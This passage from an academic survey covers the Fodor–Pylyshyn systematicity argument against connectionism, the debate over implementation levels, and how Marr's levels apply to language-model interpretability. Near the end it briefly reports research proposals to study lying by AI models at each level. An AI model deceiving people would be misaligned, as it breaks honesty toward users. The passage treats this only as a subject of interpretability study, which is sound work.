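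They therefore thought Broadbent was partly right, because the distributed model describes finer processes than the logogen model. But they put both descriptions within Marr's algorithmic level, which they suggested might need many sublevels. The higher-level description would be useful but only roughly true.

The compiler argument shows only that an exact higher-level description need not exist. Whether the mind has one depends on what people can do, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought they had evidence that the mind has one.

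### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the exchange with Broadbent as an example of how preoccupied connectionists had become with the question of the right level for a theory of the mind. They thought the question had an easy answer for anyone who accepts that the mind contains representations, as both they and the connectionists did. One can set out their argument in six steps:

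1. A level is a cognitive level if the system's states at that level represent something, and not otherwise.
2. A cognitive architecture consists of the basic operations and resources that work on those representational states.
3. Thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain related ones.
4. The only known explanation of systematicity is that mental representations have constituents and that mental operations respond to this structure.
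5. If a network lacks such constituents or such operations at the cognitive level, it fails as a theory of psychology, because it leaves systematicity unexplained.
6. If it has both, it implements a classical architecture.

The first two steps imply that the mind need not be a connectionist network just because neurons form a network. A network of neurons can implement either a classical or a connectionist architecture, so the states that represent things might be related quite differently from the neurons that make them up.

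Rumelhart suggested in 1984 that both behaviour that follows a rule, such as saying "walked", and behaviour that breaks it, such as saying "went", come from the interaction of a very large number of "sub-symbolic" processes. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that no materialist would deny this, because quantum-mechanical processes also underlie both kinds of behaviour. They argue that the claim would be controversial only if it concerned processes at the cognitive level.

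### Systematicity

Their example of systematicity is that nobody who speaks English knows how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. Such speakers could exist if people learned English by memorizing a huge phrase book, because one can learn any entry without learning the others. People do learn individual words, though not sentences, in this way, so someone can know "cat" without knowing "conifer".

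The difference is easy to explain if sentences have parts. Suppose "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, "loves" is a transitive verb, and a noun phrase followed by a transitive verb and another noun phrase makes a sentence. Then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences, and someone who has mastered the pattern can produce and understand all four. The words must also mean roughly the same thing in each sentence. In idioms they don't, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help anyone understand "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died.

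Fodor and Pylyshyn then extend the argument from language to thought. If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, then people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The natural explanation is again that the two thoughts are made of the same parts. They expect the same of animals without language. An animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle should also be able to learn to choose a picture of a triangle larger than a square. They admit that this is an empirical question, but they are "prepared to bet" on it.

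Inference is systematic as well. People who infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" also infer it when the sentence lists three or four people. A classical machine does this because it applies one operation to every sentence of the same form. But if a network has a separate node for each sentence, with no constituents inside the nodes, an engineer could build it to draw the conclusion from lists of two and four people but not three.

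Linguists had long made a related argument, that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences and so must build them from a finite stock of parts. Connectionists could reject the premise, since nobody actually understands more than a finite number of sentences. The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because it concerns only short, ordinary sentences.

### Can a network be systematic without symbols?

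Someone could design connectionist networks so that any network with a node for "John loves the girl" also has one for "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that connectionism allows this, but it doesn't require it, and a theory of the mind has to explain why nature produces only systematic minds. Goodale and Mascarenhas stress, about modern transformers, that producing systematic behaviour does not by itself provide that explanation.

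Another proposal replaces constituents with sets of features. The thought that John loves Mary might be the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. But if one just adds the features for Bill, hating and Sally to represent the thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the resulting set is the same as for the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. The features do not record which subject and object go with which verb.

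Adding more specific features, such as being the John who loves Mary, would require roughly as many basic features as the language has sentences. The psychologist George Miller once estimated that English has about as many grammatical twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that if the complex features were instead built out of simpler ones, the simpler features would just be constituents.

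A network might also have constituents but no operations that respond to them. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare this with the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. He thought of ideas as something like pictures, which have parts, but association links ideas that have often occurred together, whatever their structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn think that combining structured ideas with mere association gives you "the can but not the opener", because no one has shown how association alone could make one thought follow sensibly from another.

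The last step was less controversial. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a network can have symbols with constituents if it is used to implement a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Rumelhart and McClelland had themselves written in 1986 that simple threshold units could carry out all the operations this requires, within the limits of finite hardware. They had not pursued the idea because they doubted that such abilities were essential to human thinking.

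Some connectionists doubted that human abilities require a symbolic machine, because people struggle with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", in which one clause sits inside another. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow a sentence about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, and so on to the house that Jack built, even though it also puts clauses inside clauses. They argued that the first sentence is harder because it puts more strain on memory. The two sides largely agreed that a network could implement a symbolic machine, but disagreed about whether human abilities require one.

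The fourth step is the weakest. It depends on systematicity having no other explanation, and Fodor and Pylyshyn say only that none seems to be available. A new explanation could undermine the argument even if everything they wrote about John and the girl is true.

### Speed, damage and the VAX

Connectionists had many other reasons for thinking that brains do not work like computers. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that several of these concerned only implementation. As a rule of thumb, when it was unclear whether a claim was about symbols or their implementation, they suggested asking whether it was true of the hardware of an ordinary computer, such as a VAX.

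Connectionists often stressed that the brain is "massively parallel", with a great deal happening at once, but the same is true of a VAX computer. Although most of its programs take one step at a time, electrical activity occurs throughout almost the entire machine while they run. One could even describe the VAX as a network that passes excitation between elements with something like thresholds, but it is still a conventional computer at the level at which it works on representations.

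Connectionists argued from the speed of neurons that the brain must carry out many steps at once. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, so if each step in a process requires one neuron to trigger another, a process that lasts less than a second can have only about 100 steps. People recognize a word or a face in that time, whereas computers of the 1980s might need thousands or millions of instructions to do so, if they could do it at all.

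Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the argument rules out only the "absurd" idea that brains implement a cognitive architecture the way electronic computers do. No one knew how the basic operations of thought related to the firing of neurons, or even whether firing was always the relevant process. Classical machines can also work on many symbols at once.

They distinguish a process's absolute speed, which depends on its implementation, from its relative speed with different inputs, which is evidence about the procedure. In the four-bit adder, for instance, the absolute speed depends on the switches, while the extra time for a long carry reflects the column-by-column procedure. Sternberg's memory experiment also relied on relative speed.

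Absolute speed can still be evidence about the algorithm when combined with some knowledge of the brain. Rumelhart and McClelland treated an algorithm as implausible if it needed more than one serial step per millisecond or stored more separate events than the brain has synapses. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow for this, since they say speed has no bearing on the algorithm unless one has at least a partial theory of how neurons carry out its operations.

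Fodor and Pylyshyn treat resistance to damage in a similar way. Brain damage usually makes performance gradually worse rather than erasing one particular memory, which suggests that the brain spreads its memories over many places. A conventional computer usually keeps each item at a specific address. But they point out that a classical machine could also spread each symbol across physical space, using optical or chemical storage, or even memory registers made of connectionist networks. Conversely, a network that spreads a representation over many units gains no protection from injury if those units are all in one small patch of brain. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) disputes Fodor and Pylyshyn's answers on both speed and damage, although it accepts that connectionism is a theory of implementation.

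A finding about mental images is harder to classify. People who repeatedly imagine the letter A and then switch to B find A harder to imagine, but not B. Stephen Kosslyn and Gary Hatfield argued in 1984 that we would not expect this from a conventional computer, in which stored items do nothing until a processor uses them. If the processor tired, all the letters should become harder to imagine. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that what people do depends on the brain's physical material as well as on any program it runs, so a stored symbol could tire in a classical mind too. They say that whether the theory of cognition or the theory of its implementation should explain the fatigue is an empirical question, and they object to settling it in advance in favour of connectionism. The same objection applies to settling it in advance in favour of the classical view.

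### Molecules and geology

Fodor and Pylyshyn use geology to illustrate how implementation can be an important subject without being psychology. Some scientists study the principles of geology and others study the molecules that make up rocks. Both are worth doing, but no one who models molecules claims to have a "new theory of geology" that does away with talk of rocks, rivers and mountains. Likewise, if connectionists describe how the brain carries out symbolic processes, they should not claim to have a new theory of the mind.

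A lower level also need not resemble a higher one in structure. Nobody expects a theory of protons to look like a theory of rivers. The Roman poet Lucretius assumed that the two levels must be alike and concluded that hooks and eyes hold atoms together. Fodor and Pylyshyn think connectionists made the same kind of mistake when they modeled theories of how people learn on facts about neurons, such as that connections grow stronger when neurons are active together. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow exceptions in early vision and in the control of movement, where the layout of the nerves partly determines the input or output, but they see no reason to expect this kind of match in something as abstract as reasoning.

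Their comparison with geology leads to a different conclusion from Rumelhart and McClelland's comparison with physics. In the physics example, the higher-level theory is an approximation, and physicists need the lower-level theory to know where it fails. Geology has real principles of its own, which geologists can state without mentioning molecules. Psychology might resemble either. Systematicity suggests exact rules that apply to every sentence of the same form, while the memory experiments suggest prototypes that appear and disappear depending on the examples a person has seen. The two sides based their arguments partly on different abilities, and a mind could have both kinds.

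Fodor and Pylyshyn also warn that "implements" is transitive, so if A implements B and B implements C, then A implements C. If neurons implement thought and chemical reactions implement neurons, then chemical reactions implement thought, and so on down to quantum mechanics. Connectionism as a theory of implementation might then constrain psychology no more tightly than biochemistry does.

### What they said about existing models

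Fodor and Pylyshyn considered it "utterly clear" that most existing connectionist models were theories of cognition rather than implementation, because the models treat the activity of units, or groups of units, as representing something. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard's 1982 model of the Necker cube, for example, has units that represent the cube's visual features as seen in one orientation or the other. Units that belong to the same interpretation excite each other and inhibit those that belong to the other, so the network settles into one of two stable states. Since these states represent ways of seeing the cube, the model is at the cognitive level by the first step of the argument.

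The same standard puts McClelland and Rumelhart's memory model at the cognitive level, because its patterns of activation represent what a person has experienced. Fodor and Pylyshyn's position therefore differs from that of Broadbent, who thought the distributed model was probably true but not psychology. They regard most connectionist models as psychology but argue that these models cannot explain systematicity.

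A few connectionists had already accepted that their work was implementation. Ballard called connectionism "the implementational approach", and David Touretzky built a network that carried out standard operations on symbols, such as adding items to a stack and removing them. For other connectionists, implementation was one of four options that Fodor and Pylyshyn offered. They could also continue without structured representations, but the argument from systematicity counts against this. Or they could adopt structured representations and keep association as the only mental process, but that option faces Hume's problem.

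Connectionists could instead limit their claims to the parts of the mind that draw statistical inferences. Fodor and Pylyshyn read Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network as a model of this kind of inference. The network learns how strongly the sound at the end of a verb correlates with the sound of its past tense, and gives a new verb the form with the strongest correlation. Fodor and Pylyshyn sided with Pinker and Prince, who argued that people learning English do more than this.

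Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object in principle to treating networks as theories of implementation, though they thought networks were often an awkward way to build a classical machine. Connectionists who chose this option would have to describe their networks as operating on structures of symbols, not as spreading activation among units that each mean something. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the movement to lose many supporters as a result, since people had joined it hoping to do without symbols and to make neuroscience bear directly on questions about the mind.

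## Which kind of level the implementation claim needs

Saying that a network merely implements a symbolic process puts the network at a lower level than the symbols. "Lower" could be meant in Marr's sense, in Craver and Bechtel's sense, or in the sense of being below the level at which a system's states represent anything. The strength of Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 charge depends on which sense is meant, and a small network helps to show why.

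A unit with a threshold of 1 and two input weights of 0.6 behaves like an AND gate. With a threshold of 0.5, it behaves like an OR gate, because one active input is enough. An XOR gate takes three units: an OR unit, an AND unit, and an output unit with a threshold of 0.5. The OR unit excites the output unit through a weight of 1, and the AND unit inhibits it through a weight of −1, so the output unit becomes active only when exactly one of the gate's two inputs is active. With enough of these units, an engineer can build the four-bit adder as a connectionist network.

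### Implementation in Marr's sense

Fodor and Pylyshyn often use "implementation" much as Marr did. They describe students who object that computers can't be models of the mind because computers never forget, get bored or make mistakes. The standard answer, they write, is that the psychologist is proposing only an algorithm and the representations it works on, and that the machine running the algorithm is irrelevant to the theory.

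The threshold adder is an implementation in this sense. It adds the columns from right to left and passes on the carries, just as the transistor adder does. Someone who knows this knows its procedure, and would learn from the weights of 0.6 only how each gate works.

But the adder has this status because of what its units do together, and other networks of the same units may lack it. If someone trains a network on pairs of numbers until it gives the right sums, the training doesn't force it to carry digits. It might represent each number as a pattern across many units and add them in a way that matches no rule about columns. The formula that gives each unit's activation would then be the procedure itself, since it specifies the states and how each leads to the next, and one could run it in brain tissue, in silicon or by hand. Rumelhart and McClelland made this point to Broadbent when they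 placed their memory model at the algorithmic level.

The fact that one system runs on another does not settle the matter either. Researchers usually simulate networks on conventional computers, so a symbolic program implements the network. Smolensky (1988) points out in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that the symbols in such a program stand for activations and weights, not for the concepts people think with. The program is therefore not a symbolic theory of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly observe that when a VAX computer runs a program that imitates a parallel machine, whether its algorithm is serial or parallel depends on whether one is describing the VAX or the machine it imitates.

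What counts as implementation also depends on the description one starts from. McClamrock gives the example of the programming language LISP, which has a command that returns the first item on a list. A LISP program does not specify how the machine finds that item. The routine that finds it is implementation to the LISP programmer, but it was an algorithm to whoever wrote the routine.

Being classical also differs from being an implementation. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand (1991) distinguishes implementing a language of thought, meaning a system of mental symbols built out of other symbols, from implementing an existing design for one. Such designs include several dozen production systems, which apply if-then rules to symbols. A network could implement a language of thought without implementing an existing design, and Lormand thinks some of the most interesting networks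 do.

Such a network would be classical, as the 1988 argument predicts, and it would also give psychologists a new algorithm. "Classical" covers many procedures, so we can know that a network is classical without knowing which procedure it follows. On Marr's reading, to show that the network is a mere implementation, one also has to find a particular symbolic procedure that it carries out, and the network's description must add only how each step of that procedure happens.

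### The units as working parts

On the mechanistic reading, a unit is at a lower level than the adding because it contributes to the adding. If the unit that passes on the carry from the fours column is silenced, the network answers 5 to 6 + 7 instead of 13. The unit is a component, so explaining how the network adds requires describing what the unit does.

This makes "merely" hard to justify, because a unit that did not affect any sum would not be at a lower level of mechanism.

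Fodor and Pylyshyn's warning that implementation "goes all the way down" also loses some of its force. Components often have their own components, so mechanisms do continue down towards chemistry and quantum mechanics. But the levels aren't equally informative about a given ability. The laws of quantum mechanics are the same in a brain that can add and in one that can't, while the connections between neurons presumably differ, so the connections are a better place to start when explaining why only one of the brains can add.

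The mechanistic reading would also make classical symbols mere implementations of thought, which no classicist would welcome. Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape machine writes "A" when it finds "A and B" on its tape because a token of "A" stands in the right place. That token is a working part of the inference, so it is at a lower level of mechanism than the inference, just as a threshold unit is at a lower level than the adding. If being a component were enough to make something mere implementation, the token would merely implement the inference.

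### Within a level and between levels

Fodor and Pylyshyn's official criterion, which differs from both of these, is whether a system's states represent anything. They apply it most carefully where they warn against confusing distributed representations with structured ones.

They write that a representation has constituents if and only if its parts also have meanings. A symbol and its constituents are therefore all representations, so they call the relation between them "within level". They call the relation between a node and the units across which it is distributed "between level", because the node represents something and the units do not.

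If a node for "dog" is a pattern across fifty units, each unit is a part of that pattern, just as the token "A" is a part of the token "A and B". But the units and the pattern are at different levels, while the two tokens are at the same level, so composition can't be what divides the levels.

Size can't divide the levels either. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a classical machine need not store a simple symbol in a smaller region than the complex symbol that contains it. In a VAX, symbols that are adjacent in an expression may be far apart in memory. A simple symbol has to function as part of the complex one, but it need not be a spatial part of it. The boundary between the levels lies where the machine's parts stop having meaning, however those parts are arranged.

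The passage also describes units as "realizing" nodes. In Povich and Craver's terms, only the organized activity of all fifty units does that, and a single unit is just a part.

A criterion based on meaning draws only one line between levels. Quarks, molecules and the nonrepresentational states of neurons all fall below it, and the criterion does not rank them. It does not rank the representations above the line either, but Fodor and Pylyshyn say in a footnote that nothing prevents "hierarchies of levels of representational states". One set of representations could therefore lie below another, and both would belong to psychology.

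This possibility matters because the units in many connectionist models represent something. Some connectionists spread the concept of a cup across smaller features, such as having a handle. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that these features are representations, so the relation between the concept and its features stays within the cognitive level. But they deny that the features are constituents of the concept. They argue that even if cups have handles by definition, the expression "has a handle" is no more a part of "cup" than "unmarried man" is a part of "bachelor".

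This is hard to reconcile with their definition of a constituent. Suppose a pattern of active units represents a cup, and one of those units represents handles. Then part of a representation is itself a representation, which is how they defined constituency. They could reply that the parts must also combine by playing different roles, as "John" and "Mary" do in "John loves Mary". That demand would be reasonable, but it concerns how representations combine, and one could make it without mentioning levels.

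### One network under two descriptions

In 1990 the philosopher David Chalmers objected that the argument against networks proves too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn seemed to argue that networks can't have symbols whose meanings depend on the meanings of their parts. Yet they also accepted that a network can implement a classical machine, and a network that implements one has symbols of this kind. If the argument applies to all networks, Chalmers reasoned, it must contain a mistake.

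The threshold adder suggests an answer. It can be described as an adder, which works on numerals whose digits each stand for something, or as a network of units that add up weighted inputs. Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion is about networks that are connectionist at the cognitive level, where the nodes are the representations and the only process is activation spreading between them. A network that implements a classical machine is connectionist only under the lower-level description, so it is not a counterexample to their conclusion.

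The answer distinguishes two descriptions of a single network, which is the kind of distinction Marr made. It protects the argument about systematicity, but it gives no reason to think that the lower description is irrelevant to psychology. To establish that, one would need to show that the lower description explains nothing that the higher one doesn't.

Chalmers's second complaint was about distributed representations. The sample network in the 1988 paper has a single node for each sentence, and according to a footnote, nothing relevant would change if each node were a pattern over a cluster of units. Chalmers found "no argument" in the footnote. Lormand thinks it does contain one, which is that a network with one cluster of units need not have a certain other cluster, just as a network with one node need not have a certain other node.

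But this assumes that different thoughts occupy different clusters. If "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are two patterns over the same units, any network that can have one of these thoughts already has the hardware for the other. One still has to explain why a network that can produce the first pattern can also produce the second. Lormand calls this a programming problem and says only that nobody has shown it to be unsolvable. Still, the example gives reason to doubt that spreading a representation over units is only a matter of implementation, since whether two thoughts share their units affects what a theory of systematicity has to explain.

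### Rocks, rivers and frost

Fodor and Pylyshyn use analogies that do not fit their criterion. They introduce levels with a series that runs from quarks to galaxies, and they later describe rocks and rivers as "implemented in" protons. Neither rivers nor protons represent anything, so the criterion does not separate them. The protons do not carry out a procedure for the river, either. The remaining relation is composition, since rivers consist of water, which consists partly of protons.

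The compositional picture makes the charge of mere implementation seem more obvious than it is. Geologists explain many things by what rocks and rivers are made of. Water that freezes in a crack can split a boulder because it expands by about nine per cent, and it expands because its molecules bond into an open lattice. One can state the principle that frost splits rocks without knowing any of this, but to explain why water expands as it freezes, when most liquids shrink, one needs to know how its molecules bond.

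Autonomy means that a higher-level theory can be stated on its own and can explain on its own. The geology example supports the claim about stating the theory. On explanation, geology looks more like the mechanists' picture, in which a genuine principle can still be explained in terms of the parts.

### The user's manual

A classicist can accept everything about the frost and still defend the charge. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a cognitive architecture to the contents of a user's manual, which lists a computer's basic operations and resources. What the computer does on a particular day also depends on its wiring, its power supply and the temperature of the room, which are not in the manual. A person's behaviour is likewise "an interaction effect", and symbol manipulation is only one of the interacting causes.

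On this view, one has to show that units belong in the user's manual for the cognitive architecture. Showing that they affect what people do, or even that they are working parts of the mechanism that produces it, is not enough. Rumelhart and McClelland had also defended networks by arguing that studying them leads to new ideas about higher-level processes. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that it might, but hold that where a hypothesis comes from doesn't settle what it is about.

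This is the best defence of the charge, because no one has to deny the evidence about components. A mechanist explains how the behaviour comes about, and a classicist lists the operations available to the mind. Autonomy becomes the modest claim that one can describe those operations without describing the components that carry them out.

Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, questions whether a theory of cognition needs a level of symbols. He thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument may be sound but "proves too little". They accept that symbols with constituents can arise from the states of a network, even if those states have no constituents themselves. Corbi suggests that the structure of people's thoughts might then arise directly from the network, so a theory could include the thoughts and the network without a level of symbols between them.

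Fodor and Pylyshyn say that most connectionist models are at the cognitive level and fail there, but Corbi takes them to deny that connectionist states are at that level. His suggestion doesn't depend on this misreading, and it shows that being below the cognitive level doesn't disqualify a network as the foundation of a theory of cognition. But he offers only a possibility, and Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for a mechanism that makes minds systematic. Until someone describes how a network without symbols produces systematic thought, Fodor and Pylyshyn can reasonably keep the only explanation they know.

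### Two kinds of independence

Chater and Oaksford accept that connectionism is a theory of implementation but deny that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. They distinguish two meanings of the claim that the cognitive level is independent of its implementation.

The first view is that the cognitive level can be specified formally without saying what implements it. A programmer can understand a PROLOG program, for example, without knowing anything about the layers of software and hardware underneath. The second view is that nothing in the implementation can affect higher-level processes. Chater and Oaksford call this second view absurd and note that Pylyshyn himself wrote in 1984 that implementation affects a system's reliability and its response to damage. They conclude that the real dispute is about the first view.

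They also argue that implementation would matter even if the first kind of independence held. One way to add two numbers is to take 1 from the second, add 1 to the first, and repeat until the second is 0. This procedure can be specified without mentioning hardware, and it always gives the right answer. But it needs a million steps to add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000, and most people can do that sum in less than a second. If neurons allow about 100 steps in that time, people do not add in this way. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too low, the limit still excludes this procedure, although Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that the hundred-step limit "excludes nothing".

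The example leaves the user's manual intact, because the hardware only helps us choose between manuals that we can write without it. Chater and Oaksford's more serious argument is that Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves give up the manual when they try to explain why human behaviour is less rigid than a set of rules.

People can follow a rule to some degree, cope with noisy input, and do something sensible when no rule quite fits. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that a classical machine could do this too, because strict rules could have soft effects by interacting with continuously varying properties of the implementation. When a situation only partly meets the rules' conditions, several rules might be active to different degrees, and what happens next "may depend on how the rule-system is implemented". Chater and Oaksford answer that if how active a rule is depends on the implementation, the cognitive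 level is no longer independent of the implementation.

How much this concedes depends on what the hardware affects. If it only delays an answer or occasionally garbles it, the manual still fully describes the operations and their order. But if the hardware determines which rule applies next, someone who has only the manual cannot work out the next thought. A manual for the adder would be incomplete in the same way if the chip determined whether each carry went to the next column.

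Fodor and Pylyshyn can avoid this. They mention expert systems, which are programs that give specialist advice and often use Bayesian statistics to choose between rules. As Chater and Oaksford observe, the designers of these programs make the statistics part of the cognitive architecture rather than leaving them to the hardware. A classicist could do the same for the mind. Chater and Oaksford think this unpromising because standard Bayesian techniques soon require too much computation. That may be right, but it counts against only one way of writing the manual.

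They expect everyday reasoning to cause the most trouble. If Fred walks past the window at nine in the morning, as he does every day, we infer that he is about to buy his newspaper. The inference fails if it is Christmas Day, if someone is mugging him, or if he is already reading *The Times*. The theory of a classical machine can stay independent of implementation only if the rule includes all such exceptions, and the list is endless. Grouping them under headings such as "distractions" doesn't help much, because a road accident may distract Fred from buying a paper but not from getting to work.

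A network might manage without such a list. Chater and Oaksford borrow an example from Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues, in which a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections that the pattern for chimpanzees uses. The pattern for gorillas overlaps with it, so the network also becomes more inclined to treat gorillas as liking onions, unless it has learned otherwise. It thus acquires a default assumption without anyone writing a rule. Chater and Oaksford explain resistance to damage similarly. If similar things have similar patterns, a damaged pattern for one fruit may still lead the network to a related fruit, such as an apricot. Spreading patterns across space gives no such protection if the patterns are arbitrary.

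These examples may support a stronger claim for networks than the one Chater and Oaksford make, which is that the implementation contributes something a cognitive theory can't provide alone. The overlap between the two patterns is useful only because it reflects a likeness between the animals they represent. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's criterion, a relation among representations is at the cognitive level. If the mind generalizes in this way, then the similarity of the patterns belongs in the cognitive theory, and connectionists would have discovered something about cognition itself.

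### A level below concepts

Smolensky distinguishes a conceptual level, whose elements mean roughly what words mean, from a *subconceptual* level, whose elements are much finer features. In Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, the words "go" and "went" belong to the conceptual level. The network's units belong to the subconceptual level and represent features of sounds, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Each word is a pattern of activity across many units.

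He places the subconceptual level between the conceptual level and the level of neurons. His networks resemble the cortex in some general ways, since both have many continuously varying states and store knowledge in adjustable connections. But neurons have positions in space, send several types of signal and combine their inputs in complex ways, while the networks' units have no positions, use one type of signal and simply add their inputs. He therefore warns against dismissing a network as a psychological model because it is a poor model of neurons.

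Smolensky states the charge of mere implementation in order to reject it. The charge is that valid connectionist models implement symbolic programs, and that those programs give exact and complete accounts of behaviour at the conceptual level. Exactness matters because, to predict what a system will do, one can ignore everything below the highest level at which an exact description exists. The column-by-column procedure predicts every answer the threshold adder gives, so one can predict the adder's sums without knowing its weights. If a description in terms of concepts is only approximate, its predictions will sometimes fail, and the theorist has to go down to the features to find out when.

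He doesn't expect the same answer for all thinking. When beginners in physics consciously apply the rules they have been taught, a description in terms of concepts and rules should be fairly precise, and the underlying network comes close to merely implementing it. When experts see an answer intuitively, he thinks such a description will be only roughly true. The 1988 charge could then be nearly right about long division but wrong about recognizing a face.

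The idea of an intermediate level faces a dilemma over whether its units represent anything. If they don't, Fodor and Pylyshyn's criterion puts them below the cognitive level, and the network is an implementation. If they do, the subconceptual level looks like ordinary psychology with smaller concepts. Fodor and Pylyshyn take the second view. They say that such theories only "slice them thinner", and point out that classical theorists had long analysed words and speech sounds into features.

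Smolensky says that his units have meanings, so he accepts the second alternative. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's own criterion, his theory is therefore not about implementation. They can still object that it doesn't explain systematicity, but that was a separate argument.

Lormand tries to draw a stronger conclusion from an example that Smolensky published in 1989. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that includes units for hot liquid, a burnt odour and contact with porcelain. Smolensky describes this as a representation of coffee in the context of a cup, because the same subtraction would leave burnt-smelling granules for a can and brown beans hanging in mid-air for a tree. Since the representation of coffee changes with its context, he holds that it is a constituent only in an approximate sense.

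Lormand replies that the remaining pattern means that something is a hot liquid *and* has a burnt odour *and* touches porcelain, not that it is coffee. On this interpretation, the features are constituents that keep their meanings in every context, and the network has a language of thought whose basic symbols are smaller than expected.

Lormand is probably right about what the pattern means, since nothing in it would apply to dried coffee or to beans. But a language that can only join features with "and" is very weak. It can't distinguish John's loving Mary from Mary's loving John, which is the ability the argument began with. Lormand deliberately leaves aside how much such a language can express. Even if the network has a language of thought, as he claims, that wouldn't make it an implementation of the psychology classicists already had, because their symbols stood for things like coffee.

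### Too high and too low

In 1994 Bechtel concluded that symbolic theorists and connectionists had probably both taken the operations in their models from the wrong level. Symbolic theorists had taken theirs from what whole people do with language and logic, such as writing down sentences and deriving one from another. That level is too high, because the mind is then explained by parts that do what the whole person does. Connectionists had taken theirs from neurons, which is too low, because the parts that directly produce a thought may be large systems of neurons. The operations of those systems might resemble neither theorem proving nor spreading activation.

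Biochemistry contains a precedent. Cells store energy in a molecule called ATP, which powers most of their work. In fermentation, they make ATP by passing a phosphate group from one molecule to another. When oxygen is available, they make far more of it by oxidative phosphorylation, which biochemists at first expected to be the same kind of reaction. They spent years searching for an energy-rich molecule that supplied the phosphate, but there was none. As Peter Mitchell proposed in 1961, the cell pumps protons across a membrane, and the protons drive an enzyme that makes ATP as they flow back. This works only if the membrane forms a closed compartment, so no list of reactions between dissolved molecules could have explained it. The biochemists were right that the process had parts, but they wrongly assumed that it used the same operation as a process they already understood.

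If Bechtel is right that the mind's parts don't perform symbolic operations, a network can't merely be implementing those operations. This wouldn't vindicate connectionism, since a resemblance between units and neurons wouldn't show that connectionists had found the relevant parts. Conscious reasoning with words and rules might be an exception, but researchers would still have to find out which parts are responsible for it.

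Smolensky's features lie between words and neurons, roughly where researchers should look if Bechtel is right. Yet Smolensky admits that connectionists mostly borrowed these features too, from existing theories in fields such as linguistics, and adapted them as needed. He describes another method that would depend less on borrowing. Some networks have hidden units, which represent neither the input nor the output and whose role is determined by training. Researchers could train such a network and then work out what its hidden units represent.

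## Levels of analysis applied to AI models

Interpretability researchers now do what Smolensky proposed, but on far larger networks. Their methods range from asking the networks questions to overwriting their activations partway through a computation. Several groups have used Marr's levels to classify the results.

### Sorting studies by level

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) pair computational modelling with the computational level, cognitive psychology with the algorithmic level, and neuroscience with the implementation level. They begin with the computational level because people choose a language model's training objective, which makes it one of the few things about the model that are well understood.

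That objective is typically to predict the next token of a text. In 2024 R. Thomas McCoy and others reasoned that a model trained this way should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to make no difference. They tested this by asking OpenAI's GPT-4 to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Its accuracy at decoding messages in a simple cipher was 51% when the message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

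To study models at the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues borrow an experiment on visual search. People find a red circle among blue circles quickly, however many blue circles there are. Finding it among red squares and blue circles gets harder as more shapes are added, because the target shares a feature with everything around it. Models that take both images and text show the same pattern. They are accurate when the target stands out by one feature, but get worse with more distractors when only a combination of features identifies it. They also sometimes give one object the colour of another when describing a scene. Ku and colleagues infer that these models process many objects at once and reuse the same features to represent different objects. Like Sternberg's conclusion about memory search, this infers a procedure from behaviour, and a different procedure might produce the same errors.

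For the implementation level, they describe activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. The technique has helped identify *induction heads*, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Abernathy", an induction head makes "Abernathy" more likely after the next "Mrs".

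An induction head is a part of the model, though, whereas Marr's third question was about the material in which a whole procedure runs. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) mixes levels of mechanism with Marr's levels in the same way. It proposes Marr's levels for studying both brains and artificial networks, and illustrates them with grammar. A computational claim might be that a model can complete sentences grammatically. An algorithmic claim might be that it finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, then chooses the verb. The paper's example of an implementation claim is that a certain set of neurons encodes the number of the subject. Those neurons are a component, so the claim belongs to a level of mechanism as much as to one of Marr's levels.

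He and colleagues also apply the levels to deception by AI models. At the computational level, researchers would ask what "lying" means for such a system and what determines whether it will lie. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how these combine to produce an answer. Then they would look for the layers, units or attention heads involved. He and colleagues think interpretability researchers have mostly looked for these components and have neglected the computational questions.

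### A fourth level

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They write that many studies treat finding a component that affects a behaviour as an explanation, without specifying what the component does. Their example is research that located factual knowledge in the middle feed-forward layers of a GPT model. A later study found that knowing where a fact was located did not mean that one could successfully edit it there.

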